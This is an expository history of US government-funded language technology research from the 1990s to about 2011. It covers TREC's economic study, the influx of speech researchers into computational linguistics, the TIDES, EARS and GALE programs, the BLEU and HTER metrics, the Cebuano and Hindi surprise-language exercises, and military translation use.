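These ratios are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. In its request for approval of the survey, NIST (2009) argued that retrieval researchers were best able to judge, but these researchers had also received the free data. Of the 93 respondents, 91 had used TREC's test collections, so the sample contains almost nobody who tried to do without them. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated survey methods existed, but thought the simple question was better suited to a small sample and benefits of unknown size. The costs cover the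 data, judging and workshops but not DARPA's research contracts, so the ratios measure the return on shared testing rather than on DARPA's language funding as a whole.

The study may also have missed benefits, because it leaves out those to search engine users and to researchers abroad. Respondents guessed that a web search in 2009 took about half as long as in 1999, and attributed 32 percent of the gain to TREC. Rowe and colleagues convert this into as much as 3.15 billion hours saved in the United States, but leave it out of the ratio. That was wise, because few respondents could have known how Google would have developed without TREC. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had earlier written that TREC "revitalized research on information retrieval", but he told Rowe and colleagues that it had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s, when companies' own collections became larger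 than TREC's.

The study's counterfactual is most convincing for the early 1990s. Rowe and colleagues found no other organization, American or foreign, then working on both the shortage of data and the lack of common measures. A few years later, search companies had strong commercial reasons to assemble large collections, but much less reason to give them to universities.

### Where the researchers went

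If these programs steered the field, the change should be visible in what researchers published. *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, Jurafsky and McFarland, 2012) looked for that change in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society. The archive held about 13,000 papers by some 11,000 authors from 1965 to 2008. The study excluded the years before 1980, which had few papers.

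A computer first sorted the vocabulary of the papers into 100 topics, each a group of words that tend to occur together. Two senior researchers named the topics and threw out 27 that had no real subject, such as one made up of pronouns, which left 73. A paper belonged to any topic that accounted for at least a tenth of its text, and an author belonged to every topic of their papers.

Comparing how many people published in each pair of topics from year to year revealed four periods. From 1980 to 1988, researchers worked on grammar, dialogue and hand-built language understanding. The period from 1989 to 1994 coincided with the government's tests, with MUC, ATIS and DARPA's speech and language workshops. Between 1995 and 2001, no year closely resembled any other, as authors kept moving between topics. From 2002, the field settled into statistical translation, other data-driven methods and work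 on many languages.

Anderson and colleagues also followed authors from one three-year window to the next. Early on, people moved mostly between older approaches to language understanding and formal linguistics. Around 1990, many moved into speech recognition, ATIS and MUC. MUC researchers in particular went on to work on evaluation and experimental methods, and later on tasks in which a system learns from examples that linguists have labeled.

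The study measured how many people stayed in the field by dividing the number of authors active in both of two neighboring time windows by the number active in either. This share jumped during the period of government tests. It fell when the tests ended but stayed above its earlier level, and it peaked after 2002.

The clearest evidence that the money drew people in is that 25 of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in the archive in 1989 were speech researchers. After the tests ended, 16 of the 25 never published at an ACL conference again. The other nine (36 percent) stayed, mostly by adapting their work to written language. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the government's tests "caused" an influx of speech scientists and that a large percentage remained. In this group, those who remained were a sizable minority.

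The influx also probably looks larger in this archive than it was. DARPA strongly encouraged its grantees to take part in its workshops, which ran from 1989 to 1994, and the archive includes the workshop papers. A speech researcher who gave a talk there in 1989 would count as entering computational linguistics that year, even if their work hadn't changed. Someone counted as leaving in 1995 may have spent the next decade publishing at speech conferences, which the analysis does not cover. Some of this movement was only a change of venue rather than of research interests, and the paper's data can't show how much.

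Even so, the field's topics did shift during the government period. Researchers largely stopped publishing on the test topics once the tests ended, which fits the idea that funding had produced the shift. The field's new working habits lasted longer. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later.

It is much harder to say whether DARPA also caused the accompanying turn to statistics. Computers were getting cheaper and large collections of text were becoming available at the same time, and IBM had been developing statistical methods since the 1970s for its own reasons. These developments would produce the same sequence of topics in the archive. Anderson and colleagues did not compare authors whom DARPA paid with authors whom it didn't. They think the lasting rise in retention might come from the speech researchers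 who stayed or from the wider choice of topics and methods.

The evidence for a direct effect is stronger where a particular task can be traced from a test into later research. Named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organizations in a text, became a separate task at the 1995 MUC. Many of the researchers who worked on it in the following years had taken part in MUC.

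## 2000 to 2005: TIDES, EARS and the choice of Arabic and Chinese

DARPA's language tests of the early 1990s were mostly in English. Around 2000 the agency turned to foreign languages with a program called Translingual Information Detection, Extraction and Summarization (TIDES). Charles Wayne managed it, and from 2002 he also managed a speech program, Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text (EARS). His 2002 DARPA conference speech, *Human Language Technology*, is the fullest account of what he wanted from both programs.

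TIDES was meant to let someone who knows only English find and understand important information in any language, spoken or written. Its contractors worked on search, information extraction, summarization and translation. Wayne called translation the hardest of the four and probably the most important. The privacy group EPIC's table, *Total Information Awareness Related Programs Budget*, lists $22 million for TIDES in each of fiscal years 2002 and 2003.

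EARS was for linguists who listened to recordings. Software already helped them choose which recordings to play, but it chose badly because its transcripts had so many mistakes. On unclassified test data, word error rates were 15 to 30 percent for broadcasts and 25 to 50 percent for conversations. Wayne wanted 5 to 10 percent for both within five years, in English, Chinese and Arabic. People read faster than they listen, so an accurate transcript would save a linguist time even if nobody translated it.

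A third program, Babylon, was for soldiers. Troops in Afghanistan already had the Phraselator, a device that recognized a few thousand English phrases and played a recorded translation of each in the local language. It could not translate spoken replies. Babylon's contractors first planned to predict the likely replies to each question and program the device to recognize them. Within 18 to 24 months, they hoped to have prototypes that translated freely in both directions on limited topics. The languages were Arabic, Chinese, Dari, Farsi and Pashto.

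Wayne told the conference that TIDES already had users. He said units overseas had a system for Arabic and accented English that made their work eight to ten times faster, and several government offices received a press digest produced with another system. He did not say how the speedup was measured, and he managed the program and hoped to recruit his audience.

### Arabic before and after September 11

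Wayne said TIDES concentrated on English, Chinese and Arabic because they were "clearly important and distinctly different from one another". The differences mattered for scientific reasons, since a method that works on both Chinese and Arabic is less likely to depend on a quirk of either, and Wayne wanted methods that would be inexpensive to adapt to other languages later.

He added that TIDES had accelerated its work on Arabic on September 11, 2001. That work had already begun. *Cross Language Information Retrieval Eval Campaign* (Gey and Oard, 2001), a set of guidelines dated April 20, 2001, invited researchers to a NIST test of searching Arabic news with English or French queries. Earlier rounds had used European languages and Chinese, according to *The TREC-2001 Arabic Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Oard and Gey, 2001). The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) was already distributing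 the 383,872 Arabic news stories for the test, and entrants had to submit their results by August 5, five weeks before the attacks.

The evidence for translation is slightly weaker. The planning report *Machine Translation in TIDES* (Knight, Levin and colleagues, 2001) ranked Chinese and Arabic first, then Korean and Japanese if someone could find a million words of translated text in each. The report gives only the year, so the planners may have written it after the attacks. But NIST had picked Arabic for the search test by April, so the planners had probably already settled on it for translation too.

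The attacks did change the pace. *DARPA TIDES MT Group Meeting* (Lavie, Vogel and colleagues, 2002) records the contractors' plans in January 2002. Chinese had had a practice test in December, but Arabic would go straight to a full test in June. The LDC could not yet say when 100,000 words of Arabic with English translations would be ready. Some groups had United Nations documents, and IBM was using the Koran.

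### Congress closes the Information Awareness Office

All three programs belonged to DARPA's Information Awareness Office, under the retired admiral John Poindexter. The office's main project was Total Information Awareness, a prototype that would combine many tools to detect planned terrorist attacks. The project caused an uproar in late 2002, mostly over privacy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*.

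In September 2003 Congress ordered DARPA to close the office immediately. The negotiators' text in the Congressional Record (2003) spared four research projects, including "Automated Speech and Text Exploitation in Multiple Languages". That label covers the work of TIDES and EARS and explicitly includes Babylon. Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) reported that the surviving projects would move to other parts of DARPA and that Congress considered them uncontroversial.

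The negotiators also declared that the four projects were not components of Total Information Awareness. That understated TIDES's connection to it. In a program description preserved by the digital rights group EFF as *Translingual Information Detection, Extraction and Summarization (TIDES)*, DARPA had promised to move TIDES technology into Total Information Awareness during fiscal 2003. In the TIDES newsletter for April 2003, Wayne (2003), in *Program Overview*, reported that Total Information Awareness was already using TIDES components in its experiments and that they were receiving praise there. TIDES had delivered the first packaged component, IBM's Arabic translation system, in January.

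Language research continued after a scandal closed the office that funded it, probably because legislators considered translating foreign news harmless. The tests went on as before in 2004 and 2005.

### A score that costs nothing to compute

Speech researchers had been getting quick feedback since the late 1980s, but translation researchers had not, because people had to judge the output, which was slow and expensive. In July 2001, IBM researchers presented an automatic alternative called BLEU at a TIDES meeting in Philadelphia. DARPA then had NIST build a scoring tool based on it, as Doddington (2002) recounts in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*.

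BLEU compares the machine's output with one or more human translations, called references. It counts how many single words in the output also occur in a reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. Each count gives a precision, *p*: the matches divided by the number of sequences of that length in the output. The score multiplies the four precisions, takes the fourth root, and applies a brevity penalty, *BP*:

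**BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)**

The penalty stops a system from scoring well by printing only the few words most likely to be correct. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, *BP* is 1 when *c* is at least *r*, and e^(1 − r/c) when the output is shorter. Matches are also "clipped", which means a word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a system can't raise its score by repeating "the".

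Suppose a human translates a sentence as "the minister reached Basra on Monday after talks in Cairo", and the machine translates it as "the minister reached the Basra on Monday after talks".

| Length of sequence | Sequences in the output | Matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 | 8 (the second "the" is clipped) | 0.89 |
| 2 words | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 3 words | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 4 words | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |

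The fourth root of the product is 0.60. The output has nine words and the reference has ten, so the penalty is e^(1 − 10/9), or 0.89, and the score is about 0.53.

Suppose another system prints "on Monday the minister arrived in Basra following discussions in Cairo". This is a better translation, since it includes Cairo and has no stray word. But it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so one of the precisions is zero, which makes the whole score zero. In practice, testers reduce this problem by pooling the counts over hundreds of sentences and using several references.

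Doddington checked BLEU against human judgments from DARPA's 1994 and 2001 tests. The correlations for machine translation were above 90 percent, except for the fluency of Japanese translations, where the systems were all about equally good. The correlation was much lower for professional translators. In the 2001 Chinese data, people had judged six commercial systems but none of the nine research systems, so Doddington could not use those data to test whether BLEU favored one kind of system over the other.

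A research group could now change its system in the morning and know by the afternoon whether the score had risen. Knight and colleagues hoped that researchers would "hill climb" on the score by making small changes and keeping those that raised it. They also believed that there was no easy way to raise the score without improving the system.

Franz Josef Och, then at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), went a step further and let the computer do the climbing. His translation system combined several sources of evidence, such as a phrase dictionary and a model of likely English. The usual method set the weight of each source so that the model best explained the training data. Och set the weights to get the best possible BLEU score on a practice set. He reported the results for a Chinese test in the TIDES newsletter:

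| What the training optimized | BLEU | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the training data | 11.3% | 68.3% |
| Word error rate | 13.5% | 68.3% |
| BLEU | 17.2% | 76.1% |

The method raised the BLEU score by half without any new data, but it worsened the word error rate by almost eight points. Och himself warned that a system trained this way might score higher by exploiting weaknesses in the metric, without translating any better.

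### The translation tests of 2002 to 2005

NIST ran the translation tests every year with new articles, so scores from different years cannot be compared directly. It sorted the entries into tracks by how much data a group could use. In the rehearsal of December 2001, the human translators beat every machine on the automatic score, and systems that learned from data were competitive on Chinese news. In 2002 the best official entry in the smallest Chinese track, which had about 100,000 words of training text, scored 6.14 on NIST's variant of BLEU. Och's new training method later reached 6.80 on the same task.

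In the 2005 test, systems translated 100 news articles from each language, and NIST compared the output with four human translations. NIST (2005) published the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the seven groups that entered both languages in the main track and scored above 0.1 in each.

| Group | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.513 | 0.353 |
| ISI | 0.466 | 0.307 |
| IBM | 0.465 | 0.257 |
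| University of Maryland | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| Johns Hopkins and Cambridge | 0.435 | 0.283 |
| University of Edinburgh | 0.397 | 0.251 |
| Systran | 0.108 | 0.147 |

Systran had used hand-written rules to translate Russian for the Air Force since 1970. *Edinburgh System Description for the 2005 NIST MT Evaluation* (Koehn, Axelrod and colleagues, 2005) describes how a new group at Edinburgh adapted a system from MIT in two months. By this measure, the group did far better than the much more experienced company. Statistical methods had made it much easier to enter the field.

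Google won both languages at its first attempt. In the main track, everyone could train only on data that the LDC had released. Google also entered a track that allowed any public data, and its scores there were almost identical, 0.514 for Arabic and 0.352 for Chinese. Its lead therefore can't have come mainly from having more text. In *The machines do the translating*, Och (2005) credited computing infrastructure that let Google run many experiments and handle huge data sets easily.

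Och had moved to Google from ISI, which came second in both languages. He had developed the core of his translation method at a German university in 1999, before he worked on TIDES. DARPA's main contributions to Google's result were the shared data, the score and an evaluation in which a company could compare its system with others. Google launched its own statistical translation service the next year and would probably have built one without TIDES, though it is less clear that it would have started with Arabic.

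The list of entrants also roughly indicates who cared about which language. Eight groups entered only the Chinese test, all from outside the United States (Japan, China, Germany, Italy and Canada). Four entered only the Arabic test. Three were American, including an Army laboratory, and the fourth was a small British company. Chinese evidently attracted groups that had their own reasons to work on it. DARPA's choice probably made more difference for Arabic, but the entries don't prove this, since some groups may have picked Chinese simply because they had the data for it.

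### What the critics of BLEU found

The best-known criticism came from Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006). They first pointed out that BLEU can give the same score to an enormous number of translations of very different quality, because it doesn't check where in the sentence a matching sequence occurs. In the example above, "Basra on Monday after talks the the minister reached" would also score 0.53, since it keeps every matching sequence.

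Their second argument used the Arabic test of 2005. The British company, Linear B, had people who knew no Arabic choose among the English phrases that its system offered. This entry got a BLEU score of 0.430, which would have placed it sixth in the main track, but human judges put it first. In a separate comparison, Callison-Burch and colleagues also found that people rated Systran's translations much higher than BLEU did. A rule-based system may choose a good phrase that no reference contains, while a statistical system has learned from text that resembles the references. BLEU therefore probably exaggerates Edinburgh's large lead over Systran. The critics accepted BLEU for tracking changes to a single system, but not for comparing systems built in different ways.

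NIST had already ruled that Linear B's entry was not comparable with the others, because its team had used a search engine and knew of events after the cutoff date for training data. That is a fair reason to leave the entry out of the ranking, but it does not explain why a score meant to measure translation quality did not reflect that the entry's translation was better.

BLEU is easier to defend on practical grounds. Most TIDES researchers were comparing one statistical system with another, or with an earlier version of itself, and BLEU usually agreed with human judges on those comparisons. NIST argued that BLEU was quick, cheap and repeatable, but conceded that no single measure captured all aspects of performance. The next year, NIST (2006) kept BLEU as the official score but added three other automatic measures and human assessments. DARPA's next program relied on HTER, which brought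 a human editor back into the scoring.

### How far EARS got

EARS came closer to its goals for broadcasts than for conversations. Matsoukas and colleagues reported in 2006 that between May 2002 and September 2004, the joint system of BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI had cut the word error rate on the program's progress tests by 47 percent for broadcasts and 51 percent for telephone conversations. Cuts of that size would lower the ranges in Wayne's speech to about 8 to 16 percent for broadcasts and 12 to 25 percent for conversations. This estimate is rough because the progress tests were not the recordings Wayne had in mind, but it suggests that the easiest broadcasts had reached the target of 5 to 10 percent and that conversations had not.

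The work had taken a little over two of the planned five years. DARPA ended EARS early and in 2005 replaced it and TIDES with a single program, GALE, so nobody found out whether the original schedule was realistic. Halving the error rate on telephone speech in that time was still a large gain, and intelligence agencies cared most about that kind of recording.

### Cebuano in ten days

Wayne expected that methods that learn from data could be adapted quickly to a new language, and in 2003 TIDES tested this. In the program's newsletter, Donna Harman of NIST described the exercise as practice for a national emergency and recalled that the government had recently had a sudden need for Haitian Creole and Serbo-Croatian. The plan was to announce a "surprise language" in June and give the teams a month. The teams first held a ten-day rehearsal in March, in which they only had to collect data.

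On March 4, a bomb at the airport in Davao City, in the southern Philippines, killed at least 23 people. About 24 hours later, DARPA announced that the rehearsal language was Cebuano, which is widely spoken there. The organizers had set the starting date before the attack.

*Desparately [sic] Seeking Cebuano* (Oard, Doermann and colleagues, 2003) describes the first 60 hours. Twenty people put in about 250 hours of work. They found a Cebuano speaker within 50 feet of one of their offices. Within 12 hours they had a list of 14,000 word pairs and had begun extracting more from a scanned dictionary. Within a day they had matched the Cebuano and English Bibles word by word.

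By the end, eleven institutions had contributed. Oard and Och, in *Rapid-Response Machine Translation for Unexpected Languages*, list the translated text that they used:

| Source | English words |
|---|---|
| The Bible | 912,775 |
| Example sentences from a scanned dictionary | 214,327 |
| Newsletter of the Philippine Communist Party | 138,408 |
| Web pages | 57,914 |
| News and editorials that native speakers translated for the exercise | 23,761 |

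Besides collecting data, the teams built five translation systems, three for search and two that wrote headlines, as well as tools for finding names and analyzing grammar.

Search worked first. The Maryland group tested its system with 50 English questions, each answered by a known verse among 34,000 Bible verses in Cebuano. The right verse ranked about seventh on an average that gives most weight to the best rankings, compared with about fiftieth without any translation. Finding Bible verses is a different task from finding news about a bombing, but the group had this result within three days, and two complete search systems were running by the tenth day.

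Translation lagged because it needs more than a word list. A search engine can find a story about an airport by matching the word for "airport", even if the rest of the sentence is mistranslated. The first statistical translation, produced after 40 hours, included this rendering of a sentence about the bomber: "who was accused of rank, ehud og niguba waiting lounge defense". Ehud is a figure in the Bible, which was the source of most of the system's training data. Replacing each Cebuano word with its dictionary entries was more useful, and the search systems had to rely on that.

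After the rehearsal, Oard and Och trained a better system on everything the teams had collected, and it got a BLEU score of 10.2 percent. Untranslated Cebuano text scored 4.6 percent, because it contains many English words. A system trained on just the Bible and fewer than 6,000 words of freshly translated editorials reached more than 85 percent of the best score, so they thought a team could build such a system in a day.

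A sample shows what 10.2 percent meant to a reader. In the human translation, the purpose of a seminar was "fighting corruption", while in the machine translation it "is the resistance to cause the corruption in the government". A reader could tell that the article was about corruption, but not whether the seminar opposed it. Oard and Och thought the output would often be good enough to judge whether a document was on topic, but doubted that anyone could write a report from it.

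### Hindi in 29 days

Late on June 1, Pacific time, DARPA emailed the teams that the language of the real exercise was Hindi. There were teams at a dozen sites in the United States and Britain, according to an announcement by USC Viterbi, the engineering school that ISI belongs to. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and far more text online than Cebuano, so it should have been easier.

Ten days later, when the Cebuano rehearsal would have been over, no team had a system that worked on general Hindi text. Oard, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Surprise Languages*, a history of these exercises, attribute this to how computers stored the script. Hindi publishers used their own fonts, each with its own numeric codes for the letters, and often separate codes for parts of a letter. A system trained on text from one newspaper's website therefore couldn't process text from another's. The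 teams had to work out each code and convert everything to a common one, which took about two weeks.

They then made up ground quickly. *Surprise Language Evaluation*, a set of slides by the same group (Oard, Carpuat and colleagues, 2019), gives a total of 4.2 million words of Hindi data. Some of it came from a Johns Hopkins University website, an early form of paid online crowd work, where anyone who knew Hindi could translate news sentences for nightly prizes. A fifth of the sentences were tests with known translations, and the site used BLEU, a score then only two years old, to rank the volunteers and discard junk. In about five days it collected 300,000 words at one or two cents a word, while translation agencies charged 25 cents.

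By the end of the month there were four independent translation systems, along with search, headline generation and a system that answered English questions from Hindi documents. The translations were rough but more readable than the Cebuano ones. In a story about the 2002 Bali bombing trial, an accused man named Imam Samudra came out as "imam accused India of the sea", because *samudra* is Hindi for "sea".

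The organizers had shown that they could get a dozen groups to work on an unfamiliar language overnight, but they had less influence over what the groups built. Oard and colleagues recall that nearly all the systems were of kinds the teams were already working on. The quickly built versions were also worse than those developed over years. After the exercise, most researchers went back to making their systems better rather than faster to build, and the next surprise language exercise did not take place until 2018.

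## 2005 to 2011: GALE and its yearly accuracy targets

DARPA replaced TIDES and EARS with a program called Global Autonomous Language Exploitation (GALE). Its call for proposals, quoted in Military.com's *DARPA: Translate This* (2005), set "the goal of eliminating the need for linguists and analysts". The program manager, Joseph Olive, had spent most of his career on speech technology at Bell Laboratories. He wanted one system to transcribe Arabic and Chinese broadcasts, translate speech and text into English, and "distill" the result, which meant answering an analyst's request with the relevant facts and no repetition.

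The requests followed fixed patterns with blanks to fill in. *Rosetta* (Roukos, 2006) gives examples such as how a given country reacted to a given event, or which acquaintances two people had in common. According to Olive's *Language Research at DARPA*, bilingual people answered the same questions from the same documents, with an ordinary search engine and limited time. To score a machine, testers subtracted the number of irrelevant facts in its answer from the number of relevant ones, then divided by the number of facts the people had found. The machines had to reach 50 percent of human performance in the first year and eventually outperform people.

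DARPA hired three large teams, led by BBN, IBM and SRI. BBN's team included the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, Edinburgh and Maryland, which had competed against one another in the 2005 translation test. DARPA planned to test the teams every year for up to five years. *High-tech federal agency trying to build a better translator* (Bergstein, 2006) reports that DARPA could drop the worst team after each test, or close the whole program.

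DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2007) lists $42.9 million in fiscal 2006 for GALE and a small companion program on handwriting. Later budget documents, the last of them DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2011), bring the total through fiscal 2011 to about $250 million. Some of the yearly figures are estimates DARPA made before the year was over.

### Counting a human editor's corrections

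Olive called BLEU a great tool for research but complained that it was insensitive to whether a translation was accurate or understandable, and that it favored statistical systems. BLEU was also a poor basis for a contract target, because even an excellent translation can score far below 100 percent.

GALE instead used the human-targeted translation error rate (HTER). *Machine Translation Evaluation and Optimization* (Dorr, Olive and colleagues, 2011), a chapter of the program's handbook, calls it the program's evaluation standard. Translators first prepare one carefully checked reference translation. An editor, who need not know the foreign language, then makes as few changes as possible to turn the machine's output into understandable English with the same meaning as the reference. Software counts the substitutions (*S*), deletions (*D*) and insertions (*I*) as in the word error rate. It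 counts moving a group of words as one shift, however long the group and however far it moves.

**HTER = (S + D + I + shifts) / words in the reference**

DARPA subtracted this rate from 100 percent and called the result accuracy. Take the earlier ten-word reference, "the minister reached Basra on Monday after talks in Cairo", and three machine translations of the sentence.

| Machine translation | Editor's changes | HTER |
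|---|---|---|
| the minister reached the Basra on Monday after talks | delete "the", insert "in" and "Cairo" | 3/10 = 30% |
| on Monday the minister arrived in Basra following discussions in Cairo | none | 0% |
| reached Basra the minister on Tuesday after talks in Cairo | move "the minister", replace "Tuesday" | 2/10 = 20% |

The first translation has a BLEU score of 0.53 and the second has a score of zero. HTER reverses that order because the editor accepts any wording with the right meaning. But HTER counts all corrections equally, so the translation with the wrong day scores better than the one that leaves out Cairo.

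An accuracy of 75 percent therefore meant one correction for every four words, which is worse than it sounds. Olive's example had an accuracy of 67 percent. The human translation described an assassination in Baquba by the military wing of the "Al-Qaeda Jihad Organization". The machine translation had "the military wing to regulate Al Jihad base" and placed the killing in "the city of penalty". *Al-qaeda* is Arabic for "the base", and the spelling of Baquba can also be read as "with a penalty". A reader would have learned of an assassination, but not who did it or where.

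The evidence for HTER was fairly thin when DARPA adopted it. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) found that HTER agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did. The study used 100 Arabic sentences and two systems, one of the best in NIST's 2004 test and one of the weaker ones. Almost any measure should be able to tell two such systems apart. Three of the five authors worked at BBN, which DARPA was about to score with HTER.

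The score also depended heavily on who edited the translations. Roukos, who worked on IBM's team, reports that IBM's in-house editing of 18 Arabic news documents gave the three teams error rates of 33 to 34 percent. LDC, which did the official editing, got 19 to 21 percent on the same translations. All three teams comfortably met the first-year target by LDC's count but would have missed it by IBM's.

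LDC's lower figures were partly a result of its procedure. *Linguistic Resources in Support of Various Evaluation Metrics*, by Cieri, Strassel and colleagues, describes how each system had four trained editors. Two corrected the output independently, concentrating on meaning. A second round then reduced the number of changes, and only the version of each passage with the lowest error rate counted. LDC treated all the teams the same way, so the procedure was fair to them as competitors, but it makes the percentages hard to compare with anything outside GALE.

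The editing was also slow. Beginners corrected three or four words a minute, and experienced editors seven or more. The 2006 test had about 80,000 words, so a single pass over the three teams' output would have taken about 570 hours at seven words a minute. LDC paid its editors $15 to $20 an hour. A reference translation of 100,000 words cost about $25,000, took six to eight weeks, and then needed three weeks of full-time checking.

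Researchers could not wait for HTER results every time they changed a system, so they kept using BLEU and other automatic scores between tests. IBM's team tried to predict a document's HTER from these scores and was typically off by about five percentage points. A team could therefore improve its automatic scores for months without knowing whether it would meet the yearly target.

Olive had also tried a reading test, in which 38 people answered questions about machine-translated articles. He thought edit counts would be better for highly accurate translations, because readers can infer things that the translation does not contain. His objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure the translation itself, but analysts make the same inferences, so the reading test was probably closer to measuring how useful the software was to its users.

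### What the teams achieved

Olive estimated that the best systems available in early 2006 were 55 percent accurate on text and 35 percent accurate on speech. The first-year targets were 75 percent for text and 65 percent for speech. After five years, both had to reach 95 percent.

The first test took place in June 2006. BBN's team barely met the text targets, scoring 75.3 percent on Arabic and 75.2 percent on Chinese. On speech, it scored 69.4 percent for Arabic and 67.1 percent for Chinese. IBM did better than BBN on Arabic text, and SRI did better on Mandarin. DARPA spent three months deciding whether to drop any of the three teams and then kept them all, by which time they had already started the second year's work.

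The speech scores were averages over two kinds of broadcast, and Roukos gives IBM's results for each.

| IBM's accuracy on speech | News broadcasts | Talk shows and other conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 70.8% | 64.4% |
| Mandarin | 67.6% | 62.9% |

Both languages averaged just over 65 percent accuracy, but neither reached 65 percent on conversation. In the second year, Olive and DARPA's director made it much harder to offset weak results with strong ones by requiring each team to reach the target on a large share of the documents. Language Log's *HTER* (2008) gives the new targets for newspaper-style text as 80 percent accuracy for Arabic and 75 percent for Chinese, on 90 percent of the material.

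The Chinese systems did worse than the Arabic ones relative to these targets, even though the Chinese target was lower. A follow-up test was also disappointing. In the spring of 2008, the researchers held a panel discussion called "What the @#$% Do We Do About Chinese-English MT?" One difficulty is that Chinese names are made up of characters that also have ordinary meanings. Language Log gives an example from Google's translator, which rendered a mention of an earthquake in the town of Qingchuan as a "Green-6.4 aftershock".

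The third-year targets for speech were 85 percent accuracy on 85 percent of the Arabic material and 80 percent accuracy on 80 percent of the Mandarin (*GALE Winds Blow at BBN*, Speech Technology). According to BBN's final report for that year, *AGILE* (Makhoul, 2010), its team passed on all four kinds of Arabic material: news text, web text, news broadcasts and broadcast conversation. In Chinese it passed only on web text and came close on the other three, but its results there were still the best of the three teams. BBN also passed the distillation test.

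Makhoul adds that human translators were also less accurate in Chinese than in Arabic, so too little effort does not fully explain the Chinese results. Some professional translators may have been unable to meet a 95 percent target, at least when their work was judged against a single reference translation.

Speech recognition had improved considerably by 2008. In that year's Arabic test, BBN's word error rate was 6.8 percent for news broadcasts and 12.3 percent for broadcast conversation. The news result met the old EARS goal of 5 to 10 percent roughly on time.

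The accuracy of GALE's translations at the end is less clear. DARPA's budget request for fiscal 2011 still listed 95 percent as the target, while BBN hoped for 90 percent, according to Speech Technology's *BBN Works to Improve Rapid Foreign Language Processing*. Boland's *Fighting Words*, based on an interview with Olive's successor Bonnie Dorr, reports that errors on "unstructured" Arabic audio fell from 35 to 10 percent, with similar numbers for Chinese. Even if that is right, the systems made twice as many errors as DARPA had planned. The 35 percent also matches the first-year target for speech rather than the error rate at the start, which Olive estimated at 65 percent. The claim about Chinese would mean a remarkable recovery after 2008, and Boland gives no results by type of material to support it.

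### Sorting documents at Central Command

The military found a use for machine translation well before it was accurate. BBN installed its first media monitoring system in May 2004. A year later, U.S. Central Command, which was responsible for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, was running 5,000 Arabic documents a week through the system and sending only 300 to human translators. Robinson's *Soldiers Search Syntax* credits GALE with this reduction, but Olive's slides date it to May 2005, a year before the first GALE test, so the earlier programs deserve most of the credit.

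The software did not eliminate the need for linguists and analysts either. Before the system arrived, Central Command's monitoring office had two people, who read only English sources. By March 2006 it had 19 people, including four linguists, and worked around the clock. Machine translation had evidently created new demand for translation, an effect the ALPAC committee did not foresee in 1966.

Robinson reports that about a dozen systems were later in use, including in Baghdad. They could produce a translated transcript of an Arabic television program within five minutes of the broadcast. GALE presumably improved these systems, but the higher accuracy mattered more for understanding a document than for deciding whether to have someone translate it.

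### Where the effort went

GALE tested translation only from Arabic or Chinese into English text, as NIST's *Machine Translation Evaluation for GALE* (2010) explains. This suited an American analyst reading foreign news. The contractors had a strong reason to improve their statistical models of English, which they needed for translating from both languages, but no reason to work on translating English into Arabic.

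Arabic seems to have received more money than Chinese. In the third year, DARPA gave BBN $13 million for Arabic and later another $5 million to help it meet the Chinese targets. In July 2009, UPI (2009) reported a further $14 million for Arabic. But BBN planned a special effort on Chinese for the fourth year, so missing the target changed its priorities somewhat. Separate targets for each language prevented a team from offsetting weak Chinese results with strong Arabic ones.

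The choice of test material probably mattered as much. LDC planned to collect about 1,000 hours of each kind of broadcast in each language, and more than a million words of web text (Strassel, 2006). It left telephone conversations for later phases, so GALE at first moved researchers away from the phone calls they had worked on under EARS.

The teams did have to handle some informal language, from talk shows and online discussions, and they found it much harder. NIST used some GALE material in its public 2006 translation test. In results that Fortnightly Mailing (2006) reproduces, one system had a BLEU score of 0.282 on Arabic news text but only 0.136 on newsgroup posts. For Chinese, the scores were 0.209 and 0.145.

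Dialect was probably part of the problem with Arabic. News announcers use Modern Standard Arabic, while talk show guests often slip into the dialect they speak at home. Arabic writing also leaves out most short vowels. When IBM's researchers added the vowels to their speech recognizer's dictionary, its word error rate on one set of news broadcasts fell from 18.7 to 16.4 percent. On conversations it only fell from 25.4 to 25.1 percent, and the researchers suspected dialect was one reason. According to Boland, GALE in the end focused on formal sources and left informal language to its successor, BOLT.

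### Talking with Iraqis and reading handwriting

Soldiers needed two-way translation to talk to local people. DARPA funded this separately through TRANSTAC, a program that continued the kind of work Babylon had begun. It started with Iraqi Arabic and then added Farsi, Dari and Pashto. According to DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2008), the agency sent 75 Iraqi Arabic systems to the field for trials in fiscal 2007.

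NIST tested the prototypes every six months. Speech Technology's *Defense Agency Concludes Field Tests for Auto-Translators* describes a round in which Marines and Iraqi Arabic speakers used six competing systems in a laboratory and outdoors. NIST measured the systems' speech recognition, translation, ease of use, and performance in noise.

In *Evaluation of Machine Translation Errors in English and Iraqi Arabic*, Condon, Parvaz and colleagues compared translations from two stages of development. The later systems made fewer errors, but the mix of errors had barely changed. The systems often got pronouns wrong in English and, in Iraqi Arabic, the verb forms that show who is acting. Such a mistake could easily mislead a soldier asking who had planted a bomb. DARPA spent $16.8 million on TRANSTAC in fiscal 2007 and requested $2.5 million for fiscal 2011.

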